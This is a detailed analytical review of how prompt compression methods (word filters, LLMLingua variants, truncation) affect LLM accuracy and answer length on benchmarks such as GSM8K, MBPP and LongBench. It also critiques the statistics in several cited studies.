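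The table gives GSM8K scores for all eight models under the word filter. L1 removes function words, L2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and L3 also removes the verbs.

| Model | Full question | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 82.8% | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 74.4% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 46.8% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.1% | 42.2% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
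| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.9% | 20.7% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 41.2% | 25.5% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 13.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4% | 24.6% | 14.9% | 6.8% |

Each score covers all 1,319 test problems, so the margin of error is under three points. The output cap is a bigger concern, because it falls from 400 tokens for the full question to 300, 200 and 150 for the filtered versions. GPT-4o solved 93.4% of the full questions under a 200-token cap when told to reply in keywords. The models were given no such instruction with the filtered questions, so the cap may have cut off some answers that would have been correct.

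### Numbers without relations

The filter keeps numbers at every level in the table, so missing numbers can't explain most of the fall. The problem about Janet's ducks shows what else goes missing. Applying the L2 rule by hand leaves this:

*Janet ducks lay 16 eggs day eats three breakfast morning bakes muffins friends day four sells remainder farmers market 2 duck egg dollars does make day farmers market*

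The filtered version keeps all four numbers, but two of them are now ambiguous. The original says that Janet bakes "every day with four", meaning four eggs. In the filtered version, "day four" looks like the fourth day. The dollar sign is also gone, so "2 duck egg" could be a price or a quantity. Someone who reads "four" as a date would answer 26 instead of 18, a mistake that the LLMLingua-2 version can also cause. A reader who knows this type of problem might still guess correctly, because "remainder" suggests subtraction.

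Other problems leave even less to guess from. Suppose Ann has 8 apples, Tom has 5 more apples than Ann, and the question is how many Tom has. L1 removes only "than", and the answer is still clearly 13. L2 also removes "more", which leaves "Tom has 5 apples Ann". Apart from the stray name, this reads as "Tom has 5 apples", so the answer seems to be 5. L2 also deletes "twice", because it is an adverb, so it does remove a few quantities along with the relations.

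In *The Perplexity Paradox*, Johnson blames losses in maths on compressors that delete numbers. Adeyemi and colleagues' results suggest that losing the relations between numbers can do at least as much damage. When Janet's problem is cut to about half its length, L2 leaves 28 tokens and LLMLingua-2 leaves 30. L2 keeps every number, while LLMLingua-2 drops "with four". Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.9% with L2 and at least 20% with LLMLingua-2.

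The same model also did better with LLMLingua-2 when the cut was light. It scored 66% when LLMLingua-2 kept 80% of each question, which is 51 tokens of Janet's problem. With L1, which keeps about 48 tokens of that problem, it scored 46.8%. Adeyemi and colleagues call these two settings comparable and conclude that the collapse depends on how much text is removed, not on the method. But their GSM8K scores for the two settings differ by 19 points. Part of that gap could come from the output cap, if the LLMLingua-2 runs allowed longer answers.

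### A slope or a cliff?

Johnson claims that code scores drop at a threshold while reasoning scores decline gradually. On GSM8K, however, scores fell faster as more text was removed. GPT-4o's score fell 15 points at L1, which removes about a quarter of the tokens in a problem like Janet's, and 52 more at L2, which removes roughly another 30%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a similar curve with LLMLingua-2, losing about 11 points after a fifth of the text was removed and at least 31 more after the next 30%. Scores on MBPP, a code benchmark, declined much more steadily in Johnson's own sweep, so these two benchmarks nearly reverse the claimed pattern.

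Johnson's figures for reasoning don't show a gradual decline either. Quality is highest with 60% of the prompt left and lower with 70%. Code scores 2.14 standard deviations above reasoning at r = 0.3, a very large gap, but 0.52 below it at r = 0.7. Johnson also checks whether prompt length could explain the difference between the two kinds of task, and attributes 8.1% of the variation in quality to their different responses to compression, but the sums in the accompanying table give 10.8%.

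The prompts may differ as well. Johnson reports an average GSM8K prompt of 156 tokens, more than twice the length of Adeyemi and colleagues' questions. If the extra text is instructions, a compressor could delete much of it without changing the problem, and scores would start to fall only at heavier compression.

### Seven ways to shorten a problem

Other experiments confirm that the choice of method matters. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six compressors and random deletion. They set the adjustable methods to remove half of the text. Each GSM8K score is the average for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

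| Method | GSM8K score | Share of full-prompt score |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 33.7% | 100% |
| LLMLingua | 29.7% | 88% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 22.0% | 65% |
| LongLLMLingua | 21.8% | 65% |
| SCRL | 21.8% | 65% |
| Selective Context | 17.9% | 53% |
| KiS | 14.9% | 44% |
| Random deletion | 3.0% | 9% |

The full-prompt score is strangely low. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo alone solved 48.8% of GSM8K without examples, so something in the prompts or the scoring probably lowered all three models' scores. The ranking of the methods is therefore more useful than the scores. LLMLingua may also lead partly because it protects questions from compression, which would mean that it removed less than half of the prompt.

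KiS, a text simplifier from 2021, rewrites the prompt in simpler language instead of deleting words, and it came last among the real compressors. It has only the problem to work from, and simplifying that can remove a condition the calculation needs. Zi and colleagues' short summaries had worked well on coding tasks, but they were based on detailed descriptions of the solution.

Missing numbers could account for most of the drop in scores from random deletion. If a problem has three essential numbers and each has a 50% chance of surviving, all three survive one time in eight. With four, all survive one time in 16. The models kept about one eleventh of their full-prompt score, which is between these two rates.

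### Which answers change

An average score doesn't show which problems a model started or stopped solving. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models*, tracked 250 GSM8K problems individually on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, so it can use words on both sides of a gap. When LLMLingua-2 cut the problems to about half their length, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 25.6%.

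| Answer to full problem | Answer to shortened problem | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 61 | 24.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 69 | 27.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 1.2% |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 28 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 89 | 35.6% |

The five groups add up to 250 problems and match the two accuracy figures. LLaDA lost 69 of the 130 problems it had solved and gained only three of the 120 it had missed. If shortening had only made its answers more erratic, more of the wrong answers should have become right.

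The problems LLaDA could no longer solve were about as long as those it still solved. Huang and colleagues infer that missing relations between the quantities, and not length alone, caused the failures. This inference fits the results of the word filter.

They also asked LLaDA to rebuild the original problems from the shortened ones. The rebuilt versions scored 0.94 on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. But when LLaDA tried to solve its rebuilt problems, it gave the same answer as before only 35.2% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the rebuilding test, random deletion scored 0.93, even though the models could solve just 3% of the problems after it. A high BERTScore is therefore almost no evidence that a maths problem is still intact.

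Huang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may be especially sensitive to missing text, but their results don't show this. They compare the diffusion model LLaDA's 24.4% with the 22.0% that Zhang and colleagues reported for ordinary models using LLMLingua-2. But the 24.4% counts only problems that LLaDA solved both with and without compression. Counting every problem solved after compression, as the 22.0% does, gives LLaDA 25.6%.

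The starting scores also differ. LLaDA kept 49% of its full-prompt score and Zhang and colleagues' models kept 65%. In Adeyemi and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes from left to right, kept at most 45%. LLaDA's loss is within the range for ordinary models. LLaDA's answers also had a 128-token limit, which may have cut some solutions short with either version of the problem.

### Reasoning models and harder problems

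Stronger models lose a smaller share of their score when the prompt is lightly damaged. Under L1, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of its GSM8K score and GPT-4o kept 83%, compared with 65% for Gemma-4-E4B and 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Under L2, which leaves only nouns, verbs and numbers, the four models kept 46%, 25%, 12% and 11%, in the same order.

GPT-5.4 reasons in hidden text before it answers, which might help it compare possible readings of a damaged question. But it is also the newer and stronger of the two OpenAI models, so we can't tell how much of its lead over GPT-4o comes from reasoning. The two models that Adeyemi and colleagues group as reasoning models don't isolate the effect of reasoning either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes out its reasoning first, and that text counts towards the output cap, so it could reach the cap before answering even with the full question. Qwen3.5-9B ran with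 its thinking mode switched off. A fair test would give a reasoning model the same generous cap at every level.

Evidence on harder maths is weaker still. Adeyemi and colleagues included MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test that covers 20 subjects in science, technology and maths, so its scores don't measure maths alone. GPT-5.4 fell from 62.7% to 44.2% under L1 and 20.0% under L2. Under L1 it kept 70% of its score, compared with 91% on GSM8K, but GPT-4o kept similar shares on both tests (86% on MMLU-STEM and 83% on GSM8K). The results therefore don't clearly show that harder questions contain fewer spare words. Each question has four options, so random guessing would earn 25%, more than GPT-5.4 scored under L2. Some of its answers were probably missing or unreadable to the marking program rather than wrong.

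Competition problems, such as those in the MATH benchmark, would be a better test. The answer to a competition problem can depend on a single condition, such as a variable being a positive integer. L2 would remove the word "positive" because it is an adjective, and the answer could change even though every number and noun remained. Johnson, however, expects MATH and GSM8K to respond alike, because both spread essential information through the whole problem.

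## Why does the same cut ruin one test and spare another?

A cut does damage when it removes something the model needs and can't work out from the rest of the prompt, so the number of words removed is a poor guide to the harm. Researchers have tried to predict the damage from where the task sits in the prompt, how predictable each word is, and how much of the prompt was unnecessary to begin with. The explanations based on position and predictability are reasonable, but the published calculations behind them are flawed. The explanation based on unnecessary text has better evidence.

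### Where the task sits

Truncation keeps the beginning of a prompt, so it should do the most harm when the important part comes late. In *Compression Method Matters*, Johnson turns this idea into a number called instruction survival. The calculation divides a prompt into segments and gives each segment j a weight w_j for its importance, with all the weights adding up to 1. If the prompt has n tokens and truncation keeps the first ⌊rn⌋ of them (r × n, rounded down), instruction survival is

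Ψ = Σ w_j ψ_j

where ψ_j is 1 if segment j ends at or before token ⌊rn⌋, and 0 if it ends later. A segment that loses only its last token therefore counts for nothing.

Johnson's MBPP example opens with "Write a Python function to solve this task. Only provide the code." A request to add two numbers follows, then the marker "Code:". The prompt has 21 words, so r = 0.3 leaves only the first six, "Write a Python function to solve", and removes the request to add. The table applies the definition to Johnson's figures for typical prompts from both coding benchmarks.

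| Segment | Tokens | Weight | Tokens kept at r = 0.3 | Survives whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: general instruction | 1–8 | 0.15 | 9 | yes |
| MBPP: task | 9–20 | 0.70 | 9 | no |
| MBPP: "Code:" marker | 21–23 | 0.15 | 9 | no |
| HumanEval: function signature | 1–12 | 0.72 | 9 or 10 | no |
| HumanEval: description | 13–40 | 0.28 | 9 or 10 | no |

This gives Ψ = 0.15 for MBPP, as Johnson reports. The reported value for HumanEval is 0.72, based on Johnson's claim that the signature survives. But the signature ends at token 12, and 30% of 33 tokens is 9.9, which rounds down to nine. Johnson uses ten, which is still too few. HumanEval therefore scores 0 by the paper's definition, below MBPP. Johnson calls the surviving signature complete in the main text but claims in the appendix only that most of it remains.

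Johnson acknowledges that the weights are assumed rather than measured, but argues that MBPP would come out far lower under any reasonable choice. But no choice of weights can make the comparison valid, because neither HumanEval segment survives.

A 12-token signature survives a cut to r = 0.3 only if the prompt has at least 40 tokens. Johnson also reports average HumanEval prompt lengths of 89 and about 200 tokens. The reported 0.72 would be right for an 89-token prompt, which keeps 26 tokens after the cut, but the calculation used 33 tokens, which is too short. If prompt lengths follow a bell curve with the reported mean of 33.2 and standard deviation of 10.9, about a quarter of the prompts would reach 40 tokens, and average survival would be about 0.19, hardly more than for MBPP.

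The MBPP figure doesn't match the printed example, where the general instruction takes up the first eight words and the cut keeps only six, so Ψ should be 0 there as well. The gap is larger for a lighter cut. At r = 0.7, the formula keeps 21 of 30 tokens, enough for the whole task, and gives 0.85, but the same cut to the printed prompt keeps 14 words and stops at "Task: Write". The formula places the task too early because it leaves out "Only provide the code. Task:", which comes between the first sentence and the task. For GSM8K, Johnson lists a Ψ of 0.41 without giving segments or weights.

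*Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026), from the same research programme, already cites 0.15 and 0.72 as values the earlier paper demonstrated.

The scores don't follow Ψ closely either. At r = 0.3, DeepSeek-Chat kept 4% of its full-prompt pass rate on MBPP, 18% on HumanEval and 26% on GSM8K, even though GSM8K's Ψ is well below HumanEval's reported value. Position also can't explain why GPT-4o-mini kept between 86% and 88% on all three.

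A weaker version of the idea is still plausible. If each segment counted in proportion to how much of it survived, MBPP would score 0.21 and HumanEval 0.54 with nine tokens kept, which restores the order Johnson expected. HumanEval prompts put the function's name near the start, and a name such as `has_close_elements` hints at the task even without the rest of the signature. The weights would still be guesses. A better test would keep the words and change their order. If the MBPP example opened with its task, the same cut to six words would leave "Write a function to add two", which a model could probably finish. Johnson's study didn't test reordered prompts, so it can't separate the effect of position from the other differences between the benchmarks.

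### Predictable words

Position matters less for token pruners, which delete words throughout the prompt. For these, Johnson offers a different explanation in *The Perplexity Paradox*. Pruners such as LLMLingua delete words that a small language model can easily predict. A Python keyword such as `def` is unusual in ordinary English, so it has high perplexity and the pruner keeps it. According to Johnson, the number in "The farmer has 15 apples" has low perplexity because a number fits naturally after "has", so the pruner deletes it even though the answer depends on it.

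The argument has a gap even before we look at any data. Grammar may make it likely that a number comes next without making 15 likely. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1/2 to a number and divides that equally among 50 candidates. The token "15" then has a probability of 1/100 and a perplexity of 100, which is fairly surprising.

Johnson tests the explanation on 723 tokens from code and reasoning prompts. The first three columns of numbers below are Johnson's. The last is a lower bound on the share of each category's total perplexity that came from a single token.

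| Category | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Tokens | Least share from one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python keywords | 928,636 | 6,108,486 | 46 | 94% |
| Brackets and delimiters | 68,593 | 411,468 | 39 | 92% |
| Content words | 11,697 | 108,283 | 105 | 82% |
| Variable names | 10,227 | 55,625 | 89 | 34% |
| Numbers | 9,195 | 58,973 | 54 | 77% |
| Common words ("the", "a", "is") | 1,652 | 7,005 | 36 | 51% |

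Johnson concludes that numbers have lower perplexity than content words, and that this explains why pruners remove them. The mean perplexities differ by about 2,500, with a standard error of about 13,300. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −23,500 to 28,500, so the data are compatible with numbers being either much more or much less surprising than content words.

The last column shows why the averages are so unstable. Perplexity is never negative, so the largest value's share of the total is at least the sum of the squared values divided by the square of their sum. With mean m, standard deviation s and n tokens, that is

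[(n − 1)s² + nm²] / (n²m²).

One of the 54 numbers accounts for at least 77% of the total for numbers, and one of the 105 content words accounts for at least 82% of the total for content words. Without those two tokens, each group would average between about 1,100 and 2,200, and either group could have the higher average.

The main result for code is just as fragile. Johnson reports that Python keywords have 79 times the perplexity of content words, but a single keyword with a perplexity of about 40 million accounts for nearly all of that difference. That keyword may have been at the start of a prompt, where the model has no earlier text to predict from. Medians, or averages of self-information in bits, would have been much less sensitive to one extreme token.

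The tokens that the compressor kept had a mean perplexity of 143,768, and those it removed had a mean of 2.03. Because the compressor deletes low-perplexity tokens, it would produce such a gap on any text, so the gap doesn't establish that numbers were among the deleted tokens. To show that, Johnson would need to compare the deletion rate for numbers with the rate for other words in the same problems. The table also pools numbers from code and maths, although the claim is about maths.

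It is also unclear whether perplexity decided the cuts in Johnson's main experiments, because they appear to use LLMLingua-2, which relies on a trained classifier. Johnson describes a comparison of LLMLingua-2, LLMLingua, Selective Context and random deletion, with up to 13,200 trials, but the section on it gives predictions instead of results.

Johnson's experiment with function signatures fits the explanation badly. If pruners reliably kept code syntax, adding the signature back should have made little difference, yet it raised the MBPP pass rate by 34 points. Johnson says compressors tend to keep signatures, but also attributes the NameErrors to compressors removing them. If the MBPP prompts never contained a signature, the experiment can't show which tokens pruners tend to keep.

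Pruners sometimes delete numbers that matter, as LLMLingua-2 did with the "four" in the problem about Janet's ducks. To prevent this, Johnson proposes multiplying each token's perplexity by a weight, which is 3 for numbers in maths problems. But perplexities range from about 2 to the millions, so tripling them changes little. It adds only 1.6 bits to a number's self-information, and a highly predictable number would stay near the bottom of the ranking. A simple rule that never deletes numbers would be more dependable.

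### Answer labels

Multiple-choice tests provide the clearest case of a token that is predictable but essential. Adeyemi and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 to halve the length of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test with four options per question. The compressor removed the labels "A:", "B:" and so on. Scores for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B all fell to 6% or 7%, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 65.6% on the uncompressed questions.

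Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in and offers "A: oxygen, B: carbon dioxide, C: nitrogen, D: helium". Without the labels, a model can still answer "carbon dioxide", but the marking program looks for the letter B. A score below chance suggests that many answers contained no usable letter, so it is a poor measure of how much science the models could still do.

After "A:", the next label is almost certain to be "B:", so it carries almost no statistical information, even though the answer format depends on it. However, LLMLingua-2 doesn't measure predictability directly. It may discard the labels because labelled options are presumably rare in the meeting transcripts it was trained on.

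Adeyemi and colleagues' filter could delete a label, although they write that it keeps the labels by construction. Its lightest setting deletes determiners, so if the tagger mistakes the label "A" for the article "a", it also deletes the label.

### Cutting away distractions

Long prompts often contain text that the model doesn't need, and some of that text makes it harder for the model to answer correctly. In *LongLLMLingua*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo general-knowledge questions from the NaturalQuestions benchmark, each with 20 documents. One document contained the answer, and its position varied. The table shows the results after they cut the prompt to about a quarter of its length.

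| What the model received | Tokens | Answer in 1st document | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 documents | 2,946 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| LLMLingua | 775 | 25.5% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Most relevant documents only | 807 | 71.1% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| LongLLMLingua | 748 | 75.0% | 71.2% | 74.7% |
| No documents | 15 | 56.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% |

When the answer was in the tenth of 20 documents, the model did slightly worse with all the documents than with none. Cutting the prompt to a quarter of its length raised the score by 17 points or lowered it by 31, depending on the method. LLMLingua selects which words to keep without using the question, so it can keep surprising words from irrelevant documents and delete the answer.

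LongLLMLingua uses the question at two stages. It first scores each document by how predictable the question becomes after a small model has read that document. The score is the average log-probability of the question's tokens, together with a fixed sentence saying that the documents contain the answer. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would put the least relevant documents first.) The program keeps the best documents and then scores each token inside them:

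s_i = perplexity(token i | earlier text) − perplexity(token i | question, earlier text).

A high score means knowing the question made the token much easier to predict. Suppose a document about the Nobel Prize contains the name "Röntgen", and the question asks who won the first physics prize. If the name has a perplexity of 1,000 without the question and 50 with it, its score is the difference, 950. A word such as "of" might have a perplexity of 3 with or without the question and score 0.

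Most of LongLLMLingua's benefit comes from choosing which documents to keep. With the prompt cut to half its length and the answer in the tenth document, it scored 70.8%. Choosing documents without regard to the question lowered the score to 39.7%, while choosing tokens that way lowered it only to 68.9%. The method is therefore closer to document search than to restating the same content in fewer words.

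Damaged names cause a small part of the loss under plain LLMLingua. When a pruner reduces "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to "Wilhelmgen", the model may copy the broken form into its answer. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that restores such names from the original text after the model has answered. With prompts cut to half length, this raised LLMLingua's scores by about two to six points.

The "21.4%" improvement in their abstract is a gain of 21.4 percentage points, from 54.1% to 75.5%, measured with the answer in the tenth document, where the full prompt did worst. The version that scored 75.5% also moved the most relevant documents to the front. Cutting alone gained 17.1 points. When the answer was already in the first document, the score slipped from 75.7% to 75.0%.

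### Gains and losses on LongBench

LongBench is a collection of tasks with long inputs, including question answering, summarising and code completion. Jiang and colleagues report that LongLLMLingua raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score from 44.0 to 48.8 while cutting the prompt from 10,295 tokens to 3,283. Just over half of that gain came from the synthetic tasks, which are artificial exercises such as finding the paragraph that matches a summary. The model's score on these tasks rose from 37.8 to 53.0, while its score on questions about a single document rose by only one point. When LLMLingua compressed the prompt to almost the same length, the model scored 8.3 on the synthetic tasks.

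Zhang and colleagues also found that moderate compression can improve LongBench scores, although compression affected long prompts more than short ones overall. These findings are compatible because a long prompt creates more opportunities both to remove distractions and to lose the one passage that matters.

An average can hide both effects, so the results by task in Kummer and colleagues' latency study are useful. They used LLMLingua-2 to shorten LongBench prompts to about 3,000 tokens, an average reduction of 3.7x. Summaries stayed about as good even when the compressor removed more than four fifths of the text. A short summary leaves out most details, and the model can usually still find the main points in the compressed text. One summarising task, MultiNews, is weak evidence because its documents were so short that the compressor removed only about a fifth of the text.

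Compression lowered scores sharply on tasks that rely on the prompt's structure. Passage retrieval asks for the number of the matching paragraph, but LLMLingua-2 deleted the paragraph numbers, and some models that had done well fell below 50%. Scores for counting distinct passages fell from just under 20% to below 4.5%. On two classification tasks, TREC and LSHT, examples in the prompt show the model which categories to use, and scores fell by up to 52%. Kummer and colleagues suspect that the compressor removed the words that identified the categories. As with the labels in ARC-Easy, a few short tokens connected the content to the required answer.

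Some stable scores reveal little about compression. In RepoBench-P, a model continues a piece of code, given snippets from other files. Kummer and colleagues compressed only the snippets, not the unfinished code, and scores barely moved. But scores also held up when the researchers removed the snippets altogether, and they warn that the apparent stability is misleading. On another code task, where the compressor could remove only about 30% of the text, the similarity between the model's code and the correct code fell significantly. The researchers nevertheless write in their abstract that quality was statistically unchanged for code generation, while in their conclusion they list code completion among the sensitive or unsuitable tasks.

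The snippets may matter more to other models. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 54.2 on LongBench's code tasks with the full prompt and 36.2 with almost all of it removed. These scores combine the code tasks, so they don't show how much of the loss came from RepoBench-P.

Gains can also come from the way a study sets up its baseline. Mistral 7B did slightly better on some question-answering tasks after compression, while larger models did worse. Mistral could read only 8,000 tokens, and the stories in one task averaged about 30,000, so the "full" prompt lost most of its text before the model read it. Compression let the model see parts from throughout the story, so the study was comparing two ways of shortening it. The result is not a reason to compress prompts for a model that can read all 30,000 tokens.

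### How much of the text's benefit survives

A better measure is the share of the text's benefit that compression keeps. If a model scores 60% with no document and 80% with the full one, the document adds 20 points. A compressed version that scores 75% keeps 15 of those points, or 75% of the benefit. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with and without the source text, which makes this calculation possible. LLMLingua had a budget of 350 tokens. The last column below is calculated from these scores.

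| Test | Full text | LLMLingua | No text | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.4 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 8% |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 77.2 | 69.6 | 27.6 | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 77.3 | 72.7 | 59.0 | 75% |
| QuAC | 86.9 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 34% |

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and LLMLingua removed nearly all the benefit of having the documents. On QuAC, which consists of conversations about a Wikipedia section, the score fell by only 2.3 points, but that was about two thirds of what the text had contributed, because the model scored almost as well without it. In addition, QuAC's score measures similarity of meaning, which can stay high when an answer is wrong.

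Removing irrelevant paragraphs from HotpotQA raised the uncompressed score by almost 11 points, further evidence that distractions do harm. It also seemed to greatly reduce the damage from compression. Łajewska and colleagues infer that the compressors handle long, noisy texts badly. But both versions had the same budget, so LLMLingua had less to remove from the one with only relevant paragraphs, which was shorter. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of distractions from the effect of cutting more text. Reducing both versions by the same proportion would have helped.

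On GSM8K, the model scored 30.5% when only the worked examples were compressed, compared with 44.0% when they were left out. The model could manage without the examples, but compression made them misleading.

Łajewska and colleagues also tested xRAG, a soft method that turns an entire text into one vector. Its score was within 4% of the full-text score for summarising scientific papers, but 55% lower on HotpotQA. When the model tried to rebuild unfamiliar passages from the vector, it recovered only 28% of the named people, places and other entities. The vector apparently preserved enough of the topic for a rough summary, but not the facts needed to answer specific questions.

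Giving each sentence its own vector at first lowered the HotpotQA score from 29.7% to 5.5%, because the model had not learned to read several vectors at once. After the researchers retrained the method on shorter pieces of text, it preserved 2.7 times as many entities and improved task scores by up to 23%.

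## Does a shorter prompt make the answer longer?

Pruning words from throughout a prompt usually changes the average answer length only slightly, and some models give shorter answers. Truncation can have a much larger effect. In Johnson's experiment, DeepSeek-Chat wrote 56 times as much on MBPP when it received only the first 30% of each prompt. Even small increases matter, because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens.

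### DeepSeek's long answers

The 56-fold figure comes from *Compression Method Matters*, the truncation study of three models. Johnson, principal researcher at Plexor Labs, says related methods may inform future commercial applications. The table gives mean answer lengths in tokens, from 50 prompts run three times each with a cap of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Mean answer, r = 1.0 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | Output expansion at r = 0.3 |
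|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | MBPP | 18.1 | 45.2 | 298.4 | 1,020.4 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | HumanEval | 25.0 | 38.1 | 84.2 | 131.0 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | GSM8K | 59.9 | 112.4 | 312.1 | 684.4 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-Large | MBPP | 35.8 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 168.4 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-Large | HumanEval | 38.4 | 52.8 | 102.8 | 162.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-Large | GSM8K | 49.4 | 72.4 | 148.0 | 265.5 | 5.4 |
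| GPT-4o-mini | MBPP | 22.4 | 24.2 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval | 28.6 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 33.3 | 37.2 | 50.6 | 70.2 | 2.1 |

With the three benchmarks weighted equally, the expansion at r = 0.3 is 17.8 for DeepSeek, 4.8 for Mistral-Large and 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

How much a shorter prompt lengthens the answer depends at least as much on the model as on the benchmark. Johnson concludes that the structure of the prompt, not the provider alone, is the main influence on answer length. MBPP prompts state the task late, so truncation removes it. But all three models lost the same words, and only DeepSeek reacted very differently from one benchmark to the next. On MBPP, DeepSeek's expansion is 33 times GPT-4o-mini's. For Mistral-Large and GPT-4o-mini, the expansion hardly varies between benchmarks and is largest on GSM8K, not MBPP.

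The 56-fold figure is also high largely because DeepSeek's answers to the full MBPP prompts were so short. They averaged 18 tokens, about enough for a one-line function. On GSM8K, truncation added 625 tokens to the average answer, more than half of the 1,002 it added on MBPP, but the expansion ratio was only a fifth as large.

### The 38-fold figure and the pilot

The study began as an attempt to replicate a result from *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026), which reported that DeepSeek's average answer became 38 times as long at r = 0.3, growing from 21 tokens to 798. The later study attributes this increase to the mix of benchmarks in the earlier sample, which it describes as 73% MBPP and 27% HumanEval.

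The new measurements can test that explanation. With the same mix, the average answer to a full prompt would be

0.73 × 18.1 + 0.27 × 25.0 = 20.0 tokens,

and the average at r = 0.3 would be

0.73 × 1,020.4 + 0.27 × 131.0 = 780.3 tokens.

The expansion is 780.3 / 20.0, or about 39, very close to the original 38. (Averaging the two expansions directly would give 42.6, which is not the same quantity.)

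The calculation works, but the earlier paper describes a different sample. Johnson lists five benchmarks: 500 problems from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval, 200 from GSM8K, 100 from MATH and 200 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If each problem counted equally, MBPP would make up 43% of the sample, and the answers on MATH and MMLU would have had to average about 870 tokens to bring the overall average up to 798. MBPP would make up 75% of a sample with only the two coding benchmarks, so the 38-fold figure may come from that subset.

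Johnson also reported that DeepSeek used up to 2,140% more energy with truncated prompts. The energy figures for commercial models are estimates calculated from token counts, with each output token weighted about four times as heavily as an input token, so they are not separate evidence of a large effect. In a companion experiment that measured energy directly on a small open model, Johnson found that a 17.4% cut in total tokens lowered energy use by only 4.8%, which suggests that token counts are a rough guide to energy use.

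A pilot for the replication had the opposite result. On ten HumanEval prompts, DeepSeek's average answer shrank from 123 tokens to 68. In the main study, on the same benchmark and at the same r of 0.3, it grew from 25 to 131. Johnson attributes the reversal to the pilot's higher cap of 4,096 tokens, its different system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every problem), and its having too few problems.

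The system prompt is a better explanation than the higher cap, since raising a limit doesn't make answers shorter. With that system prompt, answers to the full prompts were 123 tokens long. If the main study had started from that length, its 131 tokens at r = 0.3 would have been an expansion of 1.07 instead of 5.2. So changing the system prompt can remove nearly all of the HumanEval effect without changing the model, the benchmark or the cut.

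### Answers that hit the cap

Answers that reach 1,024 tokens are cut off, so the averages in the table are lower bounds wherever answers reached that cap. According to Johnson, 74% of DeepSeek's MBPP answers reached the cap at r = 0.3.

That share is hard to reconcile with the average of 1,020.4 tokens. If 74% of the answers were exactly 1,024 tokens long, the other 26% must have averaged 1,010, and a quarter of the answers are unlikely to have ended naturally just before the limit. The 74% may belong to the earlier, mixed sample, for which Johnson reports the same share. It fits well there, because if 74% of the answers hit the cap and the rest averaged about 155 tokens, the overall average would be 798. On MBPP alone, nearly every answer probably hit the cap.

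The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary in length, has a more serious problem. An average this close to the cap leaves little room for variation. Let C be the cap, m the mean and x the length of any answer. Since x lies between 0 and C, x² is never more than Cx, so the mean of the squared lengths is at most Cm. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives

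variance ≤ Cm − m² = m(C − m).

With a cap of C = 1,024 and a mean of m = 1,020.4, the variance is at most 1,020.4 × 3.6 = 3,673, and the standard deviation is at most 60.6. Johnson reports a standard deviation of 98.7, which is impossible for answer lengths with that mean and cap.

The other 13 rows with capped answers have the opposite fault, a standard deviation that is too small. If a share p of the answers sits at the cap, those answers alone create a certain amount of spread. Even if all the remaining answers had exactly the same length, the standard deviation would be

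(C − m) × √(p / (1 − p)).

For DeepSeek on HumanEval at r = 0.3, the mean is 131.0 and 8% of the answers hit the cap, so the standard deviation must be at least 893 × 0.295 = 263, but the reported value is 67.4. For Mistral-Large on GSM8K at the same r, the minimum standard deviation is 355 and the reported value is 78.4. Rounding in the percentages is far too small to explain these gaps.

The standard deviations may cover only the answers that stayed below the cap. That would make all 14 values possible, but the table labels them as covering all 150 calls. Until someone recalculates them from the raw answers, the confidence intervals and significance tests that depend on them deserve little trust, though the means could still be right.

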